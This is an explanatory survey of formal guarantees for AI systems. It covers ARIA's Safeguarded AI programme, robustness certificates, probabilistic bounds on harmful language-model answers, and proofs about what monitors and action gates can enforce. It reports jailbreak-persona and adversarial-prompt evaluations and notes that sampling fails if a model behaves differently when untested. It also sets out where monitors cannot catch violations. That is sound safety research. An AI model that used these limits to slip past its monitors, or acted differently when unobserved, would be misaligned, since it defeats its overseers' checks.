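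Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list specific threats and check whether each one is real. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used formal verification on its landing software, but about half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it.

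Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. She also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, where three extra springs modelled the soft rubber of the bat well enough. The robot shows that a rough model can be useful, but, as she acknowledges, nobody proved a limit on the model's error, and a sound overapproximation requires one. She argues more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI at least requires people to write them down.

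The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should work only with a proof of safety. Dickson replied that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

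Ammann answers with a more cautious specification, under which a machine would refuse any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. Dickson had already pointed out that someone could insert DNA directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which this check would miss. Omohundro proposes a simpler specification, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would make nothing else. This has the same form as claim A, and the proof would be just as manageable. The harmlessness of the listed sequences would then be an environment assumption, for which the board would be responsible.

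Like Melo and colleagues, Omohundro recommends designing systems so that engineers can verify them. But he goes too far when he says that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property that holds has a formal proof. The theorem covers only statements that are true in every possible world satisfying the axioms, and a property of a real machine may depend on facts the axioms leave out. For example, another participant in the debate noted that a program's harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database. Nobody could rule this out without including that database in the world model.

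Some of these objections concern what is possible in principle, and others concern the resources required. Both sides accept that no proof can establish its own environment assumptions, which is a limit in principle. A conditional guarantee gives people a good reason to monitor its condition, so critics in the debate were mistaken to say that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, though calling it "guaranteed" does seem misleading. Specifying what counts as misinformation is also a problem of principle, because more computing power will not settle what the word should cover.

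The labour of writing proofs and the size of large neural networks are both problems of resources. AI is reducing the labour. Hatfield-Dodds considers large networks too big to verify, and Ammann does not propose to verify them. Modelling biology better requires scientific discoveries as well as money and computers, but it is possible because there are facts about which sequences are dangerous.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

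Since mid-2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice with a budget of £59 million. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only when its proposals met a formal safety specification, and to demonstrate this in real industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine application projects. In one, AI agents would coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. The team set out to write safety specifications and test problems because grid operators had not used such agents for lack of safety guarantees.

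ARIA has since changed the plan twice. It first cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explains that AI was improving so quickly that he expected commercial models to provide many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later turned mainly to cybersecurity and dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems, although the first-phase projects continue. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says another reason is that an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple has also become less hopeful, saying in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* that the science needed to make sure AI systems are reliable will probably not arrive in time.

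The move to cybersecurity makes the environment much easier to describe. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from May, limits its main claim to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires". It excludes social engineering, wrong settings, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as power use that reveals a secret key. *Safeguarded AI* estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave the other 60 to 70 percent unaddressed.

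There is good evidence that this narrower aim is achievable. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. But such proofs have required a lot of work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this work. In one benchmark that the call cites, language models produced verified programs for 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, the language used for PocketFlow, but only 27 percent in Lean.

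The call also acknowledges that a verified system may still be open to attack. Each team therefore works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, one week for an independent team to attack it, and one week to review the results.

ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. It also describes earlier work in which a team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. It does not report a completed safety proof for a system in use. The first cybersecurity projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so the results of the first attacks should be available in late October.

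## Choose the inputs over which the claim must hold

Even in a fully described environment, a guarantee can cover one input, every input, or most of the inputs the system is likely to receive. Researchers have worked out the differences most carefully for *robustness*, meaning that a small change to a network's input does not change the label it gives. Let *f*(*x*) be the label that a network gives to input *x*, ‖*x* − *x*′‖ the distance between inputs *x* and *x*′, and δ the largest change that counts as small.

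- *Pointwise* robustness at a given input *x*<sub>0</sub>: for every *x*, if ‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖ ≤ δ, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*<sub>0</sub>).
- *Global* robustness: for every *x* and *x*′, if ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ δ, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′).
- *Distributional* robustness: if *x* and *x*′ come from a stated distribution *D* and lie within δ of each other, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) with probability at least 1 − ε.

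*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) gives the first two formulas and a variant of the third for networks whose outputs are numbers. In the variant, the outputs may differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.

### Interval bounds around one input

Suppose a small network decides whether to approve a payment request. It has two inputs, each a rating from 0 to 10: the size of the payment, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and how well the company knows the supplier, *x*<sub>2</sub>. Two ReLU units feed a score *y*:

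*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>), *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub>

The network approves the request if *y* is above 0 and rejects it otherwise. For the request (6, 4), *h*<sub>1</sub> is 10, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 2 and *y* is 6, so the network approves. *Interval bounds* can prove that it would still approve if each rating changed by up to 0.5:

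1. *x*<sub>1</sub> lies between 5.5 and 6.5, and *x*<sub>2</sub> between 3.5 and 4.5.
2. *h*<sub>1</sub> therefore lies between 9 and 11, and *h*<sub>2</sub> between 1 and 3.
3. *y* is therefore at least 9 − 2 × 3 = 3.

These few sums cover infinitely many requests. But if the ratings can change by up to 1.2, the same method gives *h*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 7.6, *h*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 4.4 and *y* ≥ −1.2, which is too low to prove the claim. The lowest score in that range is actually 1.2, at (7.2, 2.8). The method gives a lower bound because it combines the smallest *h*<sub>1</sub>, which needs a small payment, with the largest *h*<sub>2</sub>, which needs a large one. The method is sound but incomplete, and in deeper networks the bounds usually get looser with each layer. A verifier can tighten them by splitting the range into smaller pieces, but this takes more computation.

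At (8, 2) the score is −2 and the network rejects the request, so nobody could prove robustness for changes of up to 2. The proof for 0.5 covers no request outside its range, so it can't be used to detect that the answer changes so close by. It also doesn't show that approval was the right answer. Mangal and colleagues add that people pick the inputs for such proofs ad hoc, because there is no principled way to choose them.

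*Randomised smoothing* offers pointwise guarantees for networks that are too large for good interval bounds. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives one label with probability at least *p*, where *p* > 0.5. The majority label then stays the same within a straight-line distance of σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) from the input, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 1 and *p* = 0.9, that distance is 1.28. This works because a small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the probability of each label changes only slightly too. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and holds only with a stated confidence because *p* is estimated by sampling.

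### Global robustness and the decision boundary

No network that uses both labels can have the same stability around every input (global robustness) if small steps lead from any input to any other. For example, we can move from the approved request (6, 4) to the rejected request (8, 2) by changing each rating by 0.1 at a time. The network approves (7.4, 2.6) and rejects the next request, (7.5, 2.5). With smaller steps the label would change elsewhere, but it must change at some step, and the two requests on either side of that step violate global robustness. Better training cannot remove the violation unless it makes the network give every input the same label.

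The obstacle arises because robustness requires neighbouring inputs to get the same answer. Claim A, that the assistant never pays an unapproved account, can hold for all inputs because it puts a condition on each input separately.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires a stable label only where the network is confident. Classifiers usually end with a *softmax*, which turns their raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the network's confidence. The new condition is that for every *x* and *x*′, if ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ δ and the confidence at *x* is above a threshold κ, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′). The label may still change at a boundary if confidence is low on both sides.

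To check the condition, they put two copies of the network side by side and search for a pair of inputs that violates it. They use Marabou, a successor to the solver that Katz and colleagues ran on ACAS Xu. Marabou can't process the curve in the softmax, so they approximate it with 35 straight segments. They tested four networks of up to 50 units, trained on public data about borrowers, incomes, law students and criminal defendants.

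For the credit network, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for the larger changes they tried. A search for the lowest workable threshold took 45 seconds. They report proofs for the other three networks at thresholds above 0.5, but two of those results need careful interpretation. The income and law school networks have only two labels, so their confidence is never below 0.5, and a threshold of exactly 0.5 excludes only ties. By the stepping argument, a two-label network could pass at that threshold only if its label never changed as its continuous inputs varied.

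Athavale and colleagues also checked whether changing a person's ethnicity could change the label a network assigned when everything else stayed almost the same. The network was trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that judges use to predict reoffending. Ethnicity did change the label, in one case at 96.9 percent confidence. After nearly three hours of computation, they could rule out such cases only above 99.9 percent. They did not determine whether any exist between those two confidence levels.

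That gap comes from approximating the softmax. For *n* labels, the error can reach (*n* − 2)/(√(*n* − 1) + 1)<sup>2</sup>, plus a small term for the straight segments. The first term is 0 for two labels, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten, so the method suits networks with two to five labels. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its possible error is close to 1. A network that is never confident would also meet the condition trivially. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that nobody should want an accurate network with low confidence.

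Another repair lets the network abstain. As Athavale and colleagues describe it, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add the answer "don't know" for inputs whose two best labels have scores too close together. The required margin depends on a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. In the payments example, changing each rating by up to *d* changes *y* by at most 4*d*, so a change of 0.5 moves the score by at most 2. If the network abstains whenever *y* is between −2 and 2, a request within 0.5 of an approved one may get "don't know" but never a rejection. Somebody then has to handle the undecided requests. A network that always abstained would be perfectly robust, so the guarantee means little unless we also know the share of inputs on which the network abstains.

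### What 10,000 clean samples permit

Mangal and colleagues think global robustness is too strict for ordinary use because most real networks violate it somewhere, perhaps only on inputs that rarely occur. They propose using bounds to set aside the input pairs that provably satisfy the property, then sampling the rest to estimate how often it fails. Many distributional claims rely only on sampling.

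Suppose a company draws 10,000 requests independently from *D* and finds no failures. As with the self-driving car, the 95 percent upper bound is the failure probability *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10,000</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>

At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 300,000. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5 percent between errors in both directions. With 10,000 clean samples, its upper bound is 3.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, or 370,000 failures per billion uses.

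The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. This matters for claim C, because a reviewer can easily miss a deceptive message. The samples also have to be new. If developers correct the model after a failed test and repeat the test with the same requests, a clean result is weak evidence about other requests.

The bound holds only for *D*. Suppose an assistant fails on every request in Welsh, and one request in 100,000 is in Welsh. A sample of 10,000 requests has a 90 percent chance of containing none in Welsh. If the company opens an office in Wales and the share rises to one in 100, the assistant will fail on ten million of the next billion requests, about 33 times as many as the original bound allowed. If people can ensure that no kind of input becomes more than *c* times as common as it was in the test,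 they can multiply the old bound by *c* to get one that still holds. Here *c* is 1,000, so the new bound is 30 percent, which is correct but too high to be useful.

No such limit exists if an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can keep sending a request that was very rare under *D*, such as one with a hidden trigger phrase. For this reason, Mangal and colleagues restrict their definition to settings without an adversary. A claim that holds against an attacker must cover every input the attacker can send. Sampling also relies on claim B, that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

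### Nearby prompts and random answers

For images, a small change can mean a slightly different colour value in each pixel, but prompts have no agreed equivalent. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase may replace every word and keep the meaning. Researchers can measure distance between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, but a point close to a prompt's embedding may not correspond to any text. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) concludes that proofs covering all inputs close to a given one do not naturally apply to prompt-based attacks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one prompt is weak evidence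 about its paraphrases.

Some researchers use embeddings anyway. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certificates for single turns to whole conversations. If each turn is safe with probability at least *p*, the simplest bound for *k* turns is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At *p* = 0.99, this falls to 82 percent after 20 turns and 37 percent after 100. The paper obtains tighter bounds by dividing the embedding space into regions and treating turns within a region separately from moves between regions. The result's value to a user depends on how well those regions match real differences between conversations.

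Language models add a second source of chance because they usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without further restrictions a model could in principle write any text. The claim that the network never writes a particular sentence is then false, although the probability of that sentence may be tiny. Claim A avoids the problem because ordinary software checks the payment after the model has written its order. Without such a check, a guarantee has to limit the probability of the unwanted output and state whether that probability is over random prompts, random answers or both.

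### Recent bounds for language models

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to one fixed prompt. The method requires an *oracle*, a deterministic program that accepts or rejects a complete answer. The verifier treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and it calculates each branch's probability from the model. It explores the most probable unfinished branch first. If it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.60 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.25, the remaining 0.15 is undecided. This proves that the probability of an acceptable answer is between 0.60 and 0.75, with no need for a confidence level.

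They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, placing each request in an adversarial context such as a jailbreak persona. They called a prompt "risky" if they could prove that the model gave unacceptable answers more than 10 percent of the time, "safe" if they could prove that it did not, and "open" if they could prove neither. On toxic language, Llama 3.3 70B had 279 risky prompts, 1 safe and 20 open. With the same computing budget, a verifier that sampled answers could show only 34 to be risky and left 266 open. The best model on this task, Qwen3-4B, had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe and 104 open.

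BEAVER is therefore much better at exposing bad models than at certifying good ones. A "safe" prompt may still produce an unacceptable answer one time in ten. Even for Qwen3-4B, an average of 22 percent of the probability on the toxicity task remained unresolved, so these bounds are far too wide to establish a failure rate of 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the tree grows exponentially with length. The method also needs the model's exact token probabilities, and its results hold only for one way of sampling from them. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the oracle, which for toxicity was another neural network.

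They also combine the proofs with sampling to cover many prompts. In the privacy task, an answer was unacceptable if it contained an email address from a leaked company archive. With 95 percent confidence, each of the five models was risky on at least 42 percent of the adversarial prompts in this task. Prompts that the proofs left undecided counted as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

Any such figure depends on the prompts sampled. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing the distribution of prompts, so that others can inspect and change it. A Lumos program samples prompts independently and calculates a confidence interval from the results. *Lumos* reports, with 95 percent confidence, at least a 24 percent chance that Qwen3-4B reveals private email information under the paper's adversarial prompts. It also reports that at most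 10 percent of answers from Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, were safe on scenes in which a car turns right in the rain. Writing the distribution down makes such claims easier to criticise, but it does not show that the sampled scenes resemble real traffic.

Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of distribution matters. Their framework, C³LLM, covers conversations in which someone approaches a harmful goal through a series of less obviously harmful questions. They wrote 100 questions for each of 68 goals and sampled 50 conversations for each goal and distribution. GPT-4o judged whether any answer was catastrophic. The table gives the median 95 percent intervals for the probability of a catastrophic answer in the cybercrime scenarios, under two of the four distributions.

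| Model | Unrelated questions, some with a jailbreak | Related questions that end close to the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Related questions were more dangerous for Claude Sonnet 4, while jailbreaks were more dangerous for DeepSeek-R1. An attacker would choose whichever worked better, so neither column puts an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. Nova Premier's interval in the first column has the lowest upper limit that 50 samples can give, 1 − 0.025<sup>1/50</sup>, or 7.1 percent. None of the intervals accounts for mistakes by GPT-4o.

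### Estimating very rare answers

Some harmful answers are too rare for ordinary tests to find. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

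To avoid so much sampling, they use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample answers from the altered model, and correct for the change. If *q*(*x*) is the altered model's probability of writing answer *x*, *p*(*x*) is the original's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is the average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the samples. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. Then the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 10<sup>−4</sup>.

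The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 10<sup>−4</sup>. The estimate is correct on average, but it is not a bound. A single run can give a value that is far too low if the original model has a way of answering harmfully that the altered model seldom uses.

Nazeri and colleagues prove lower bounds instead. Like BEAVER, their algorithm explores the tree of possible answers, but it favours branches where the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds can never exceed the true probability of harm, so the bound is sound even if the search is poor. In one test, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of a bomb. After 1,000 tokens, the algorithm had proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.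 Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5 percent. The true probability could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by about five orders of magnitude. The oracle merely looked for three chemical names, so even a refusal that mentioned one would have counted as harmful.

Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. They built their own version of the algorithm and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. Their version identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER did and could not certify any as safe.

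## Decide what the claim says about time

Samples and bounds describe what a system does on inputs that somebody can list or draw, but a claim that uses "never" or "eventually" also covers future behavior that nobody has observed. Suppose a company wants its payments system to get a manager's approval before every payment and to answer every request eventually. The system violates the first requirement at the moment it makes an unapproved payment. The second requirement has no such moment of failure, because a request that has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

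### Safety and liveness properties

Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined the second kind of claim. In that paper, a trace is an infinite sequence of states, and if a run stops, its last state repeats forever. A property *P* is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set.

- *P* is a *safety property* if every trace outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In symbols, for every trace σ ∉ *P* there is a number *i* such that σ<sub>*i*</sub>β ∉ *P* for every infinite β, where σ<sub>*i*</sub> is the first *i* states of σ.
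- *P* is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning can still turn out well. In symbols, for every finite α there is an infinite β such that αβ ∈ *P*.

"A manager approves every payment before it is made" is a safety property, since a later approval does not change the order of events. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, since the system can always still answer any outstanding request. A claim that combines the two is neither. It is not a safety property because a trace can violate it by leaving one request unanswered forever, though the system could have answered at any point, and it is not a liveness property because nothing that happens later can correct an unapproved payment.

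The combined claim is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of traces is such an intersection. Given any property *P*, let *S* contain the traces that never reach a point where *P* has become impossible. Let *L* contain the traces that either satisfy *P* or reach such a point. A trace in both *S* and *L* never reaches the point, so it satisfies *P*, and every trace that satisfies *P* is in both. *S* is a safety property because any trace outside it has a finite beginning after which *P* is impossible. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in *L*. If *P* is still possible, some continuation satisfies it, and if *P* is already impossible, every continuation is in *L*.

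Dividing a claim into safety and liveness parts is useful because the two parts need different proofs. The theorem alone does not show this. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as the system has at least two states, and that division has little use. Safety properties need an invariant, like the one for the expenses program. Liveness properties need a quantity that cannot keep falling for ever, such as a request's place in a queue. If the system answers the request at the front at every step, a request in twelfth place moves up one place each time and gets its answer at the twelfth step.

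The queue argument assumes that the system keeps taking steps, but the invariant argument does not, because a crashed server makes no unapproved payments. For the same reason, a system that does nothing meets any specification that consists only of prohibitions. For example, an expenses program that refused every request would never exceed its budget.

### Proving, refuting, confirming and enforcing

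"Checking" a claim about time can mean any of four things. An engineer can *prove* that a system has the property by analysing its design. Someone watching a run may be able to *refute* the claim, if the run contains a violation, or to *confirm* it, if the run has already done everything the claim requires. A monitor may be able to *enforce* the claim by stepping in before a violation. The last column of the table covers monitors that can only halt the system.

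| Claim | Usual proof | Can watching refute it? | Can watching confirm it? | Can halting enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment goes out without approval | Invariant | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant eventually sends the auditor a report | Falling quantity | No | Yes | No |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | Falling quantity | No | No | No |
| Every request gets an answer within 60 seconds | Invariant | Yes | No | No |
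| Every request gets an answer within 1,000 program steps | Invariant | Yes | No | Yes |

The second and third claims are both liveness properties, but observing a system for a finite time can confirm only the second. *Defining Safety and Liveness* (2020) illustrates the difference with a variable *x*. "*x* is eventually 0" comes true at a definite point, whereas "*x* is 0 infinitely often" depends on the whole infinite run. Similarly, one report to the auditor confirms the second claim, but no number of observations can confirm the third, because another request can always arrive.

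Researchers call a property *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. The first claim in the table is monitorable, because an unapproved payment would settle it, and the third is not. A monitorable property may still never get a verdict, because a monitor checking a prohibition can't reach one as long as the system complies. The company's combined claim about approvals and answers also counts as monitorable, because an unapproved payment would refute it, even though no monitor could ever establish that a request will stay unanswered. Splitting a claim first and asking whether each part is monitorable is therefore safer.

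### What halting can enforce

Firewalls and operating system access controls observe each step a program is about to take and stop the program if the step would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor sees one run, up to the present, so it cannot base its decision on other possible runs or on the future. If it would reject the run so far, it cannot wait to see whether the run improves, because the program might stop there. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that a monitor can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

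One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, so the seller can take the money and do nothing more without breaking the monitor's rule.

Such monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. If a rule limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, a violation can be detected at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it because halting the program does not stop the clock. Schneider points out that the monitor could enforce the rule if the wait were measured in program steps instead of seconds. This would be little help to the person waiting, since a halted program would not provide the resource.

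Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, account for such cases by separating actions that a monitor can control from those, such as the tick of a clock, that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse every login until enough ticks have passed, so it can enforce this rule.
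- A delivery must follow each request within three time units, unless the system stops in the meantime. After the third tick the delivery could still arrive, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick.

Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, so Basin and colleagues define a narrower kind in which every violation must result from an action the monitor controls.

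### Gates for irreversible actions

AI agents take many irreversible actions, such as sending money or an email. Ray's preprint *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) studies a *gate* that receives each action an agent proposes and allows, blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. The gate knows which actions have taken effect so far. For the first theorem, Ray assumes that the gate also gets correct answers to any factual questions the policy depends on, and leaves judges that answer them wrongly to a separate analysis.

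A gate enforces a policy if it is sound and transparent. It is *sound* if the actions that take effect comply with the policy whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if it changes nothing when the agent's proposals already comply. Without the transparency requirement, a gate that blocks everything would count as enforcing any prohibition.

By Theorem 1, a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy allows at least one run, the policy is a safety property, and the gate's program can determine from the history so far whether the policy has been violated. Two of Ray's examples for a payments assistant meet these conditions. One caps how much each recipient can get in a day, so the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and relies on a trusted clock for the date. The other forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user revokes its access.

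A transparent gate, which must not interfere with compliant runs, cannot enforce the policy that every payment eventually gets a confirmation. If the gate allows the first payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot get the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that might have complied. Ray's general proof has the same structure. It takes a run that violates the policy even though every finite beginning of it could have continued into a compliant run. A transparent gate has to allow each step of such a run, so it allows the entire violation.

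Ray's definition of soundness is too weak for this argument. It requires only that a run never reaches a point after which it can no longer comply with the policy. A liveness property has no such points, so a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing the confirmation policy. The theorem holds if soundness means that the whole run complies, and the proof implicitly relies on that meaning.

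A gate cannot enforce more policies by replacing actions or deciding at random. *Edit automata*, an older type of monitor, can enforce the confirmation policy because they can hold back a payment and release it once the confirmation arrives. A company could get much the same result by changing the rule to require confirmation before each payment. The new rule is a safety property, but it does not work when the confirmation depends on the payment, as a receipt does.

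An enforceable policy can still be hard to understand. Ray proves that if a rule language includes two counters that can go up and down, no procedure can always determine whether a set of rules forbids anything. Such a procedure does exist for a more limited language, where counters only go up and can only be compared with constants. That language can still express the daily cap and the ban after revocation.

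### Judging programs before they run

A gatekeeper could read a program that an AI assistant has written and decide whether to run it, instead of monitoring each action. The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines what the gatekeeper could establish if programs may use unlimited time and memory. A category of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every program in it and never accepts any other. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the category. Pérez-Acle shows that a category is confirmable exactly when every program in it, and no other program, has a checkable certificate.

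The gatekeeper can confirm that a program violates a prohibition by running it until it does the forbidden thing. But no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that complies. For example, if paying strangers is forbidden, a program that simulates another computation and pays a stranger if that computation finishes is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A procedure that confirmed every safe program could therefore identify every computation that never finishes. Anyone can identify the others by waiting for them to finish, so this would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

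Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify that the program is safe.

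No procedure can confirm every violation of the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer, or every case of compliance with it. A program that answers only once a simulated computation has finished violates the requirement exactly when the computation runs forever. Another program could simulate *n* steps of the computation when it receives request number *n*, and answer unless the computation has finished by then. This program complies exactly when the computation runs forever. A procedure that confirmed every violation, or every case of compliance, would again solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle proves both results for confidentiality, which requires comparing runs.

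These results follow a general rule, the *finite-record criterion*. A category that depends only on what programs visibly do is confirmable exactly when a computer can list a collection of finite records such that a program belongs to the category if and only if its behaviour includes one of them. "Has paid a stranger" meets the criterion because one log entry showing such a payment is enough to confirm it. "Never pays a stranger" does not, because a program that has behaved well so far could still pay a stranger at its next step. "Answers every request" also fails, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

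Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. Finite evidence can then establish compliance. But a rule rewritten this way may be much weaker than the original. "The assistant obtains an approval before its first payment" can be confirmed, but it allows the second payment to go to anyone.

Like the other undecidability results, these theorems do not rule out proofs about particular programs. The Linux kernel, for example, checks small extension programs before running them and rejects any it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. Pérez-Acle shows that a system that screens programs this way needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must accept and none that it must reject.

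No sound list of this kind can include every safe program. For any such list, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the list omits and that is only slightly longer than the list's checking program. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing if it finds one that the checker accepts. A sound checker can never accept such a certificate, so the program is safe but not on the list.

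### Time limits and their cost

If every program has to stop after *T* steps, the gatekeeper can answer all of these questions by running the program for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than that. For any checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker returns "permitted", the program pays a stranger, and if it returns "forbidden", the program does nothing. The checker is therefore wrong whenever it finishes early enough for the program to act on its verdict.

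A checker that is always right must therefore spend about *T* steps on this program, which is no faster than running it in a sandbox. The exact bound includes a constant factor and assumes that programs can simulate one another efficiently. A faster checker has to make mistakes or leave some cases undecided. For programs that use *m* bits of memory, a checker that is always right needs around 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, so the finite memory of real computers makes checking little easier.

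A time limit also narrows the claim to the first *T* steps. The limited claim means the same as "never" only if something stops the program after step *T*, as the PocketFlow software does with its agents.

Short tests may still work well on ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6 percent of them unsafe, and tested how many of the unsafe ones a time-limited check would miss.

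| Length of test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 16 steps | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 steps | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 steps | 2 programs in the whole sample |
| 128 steps or more | None |

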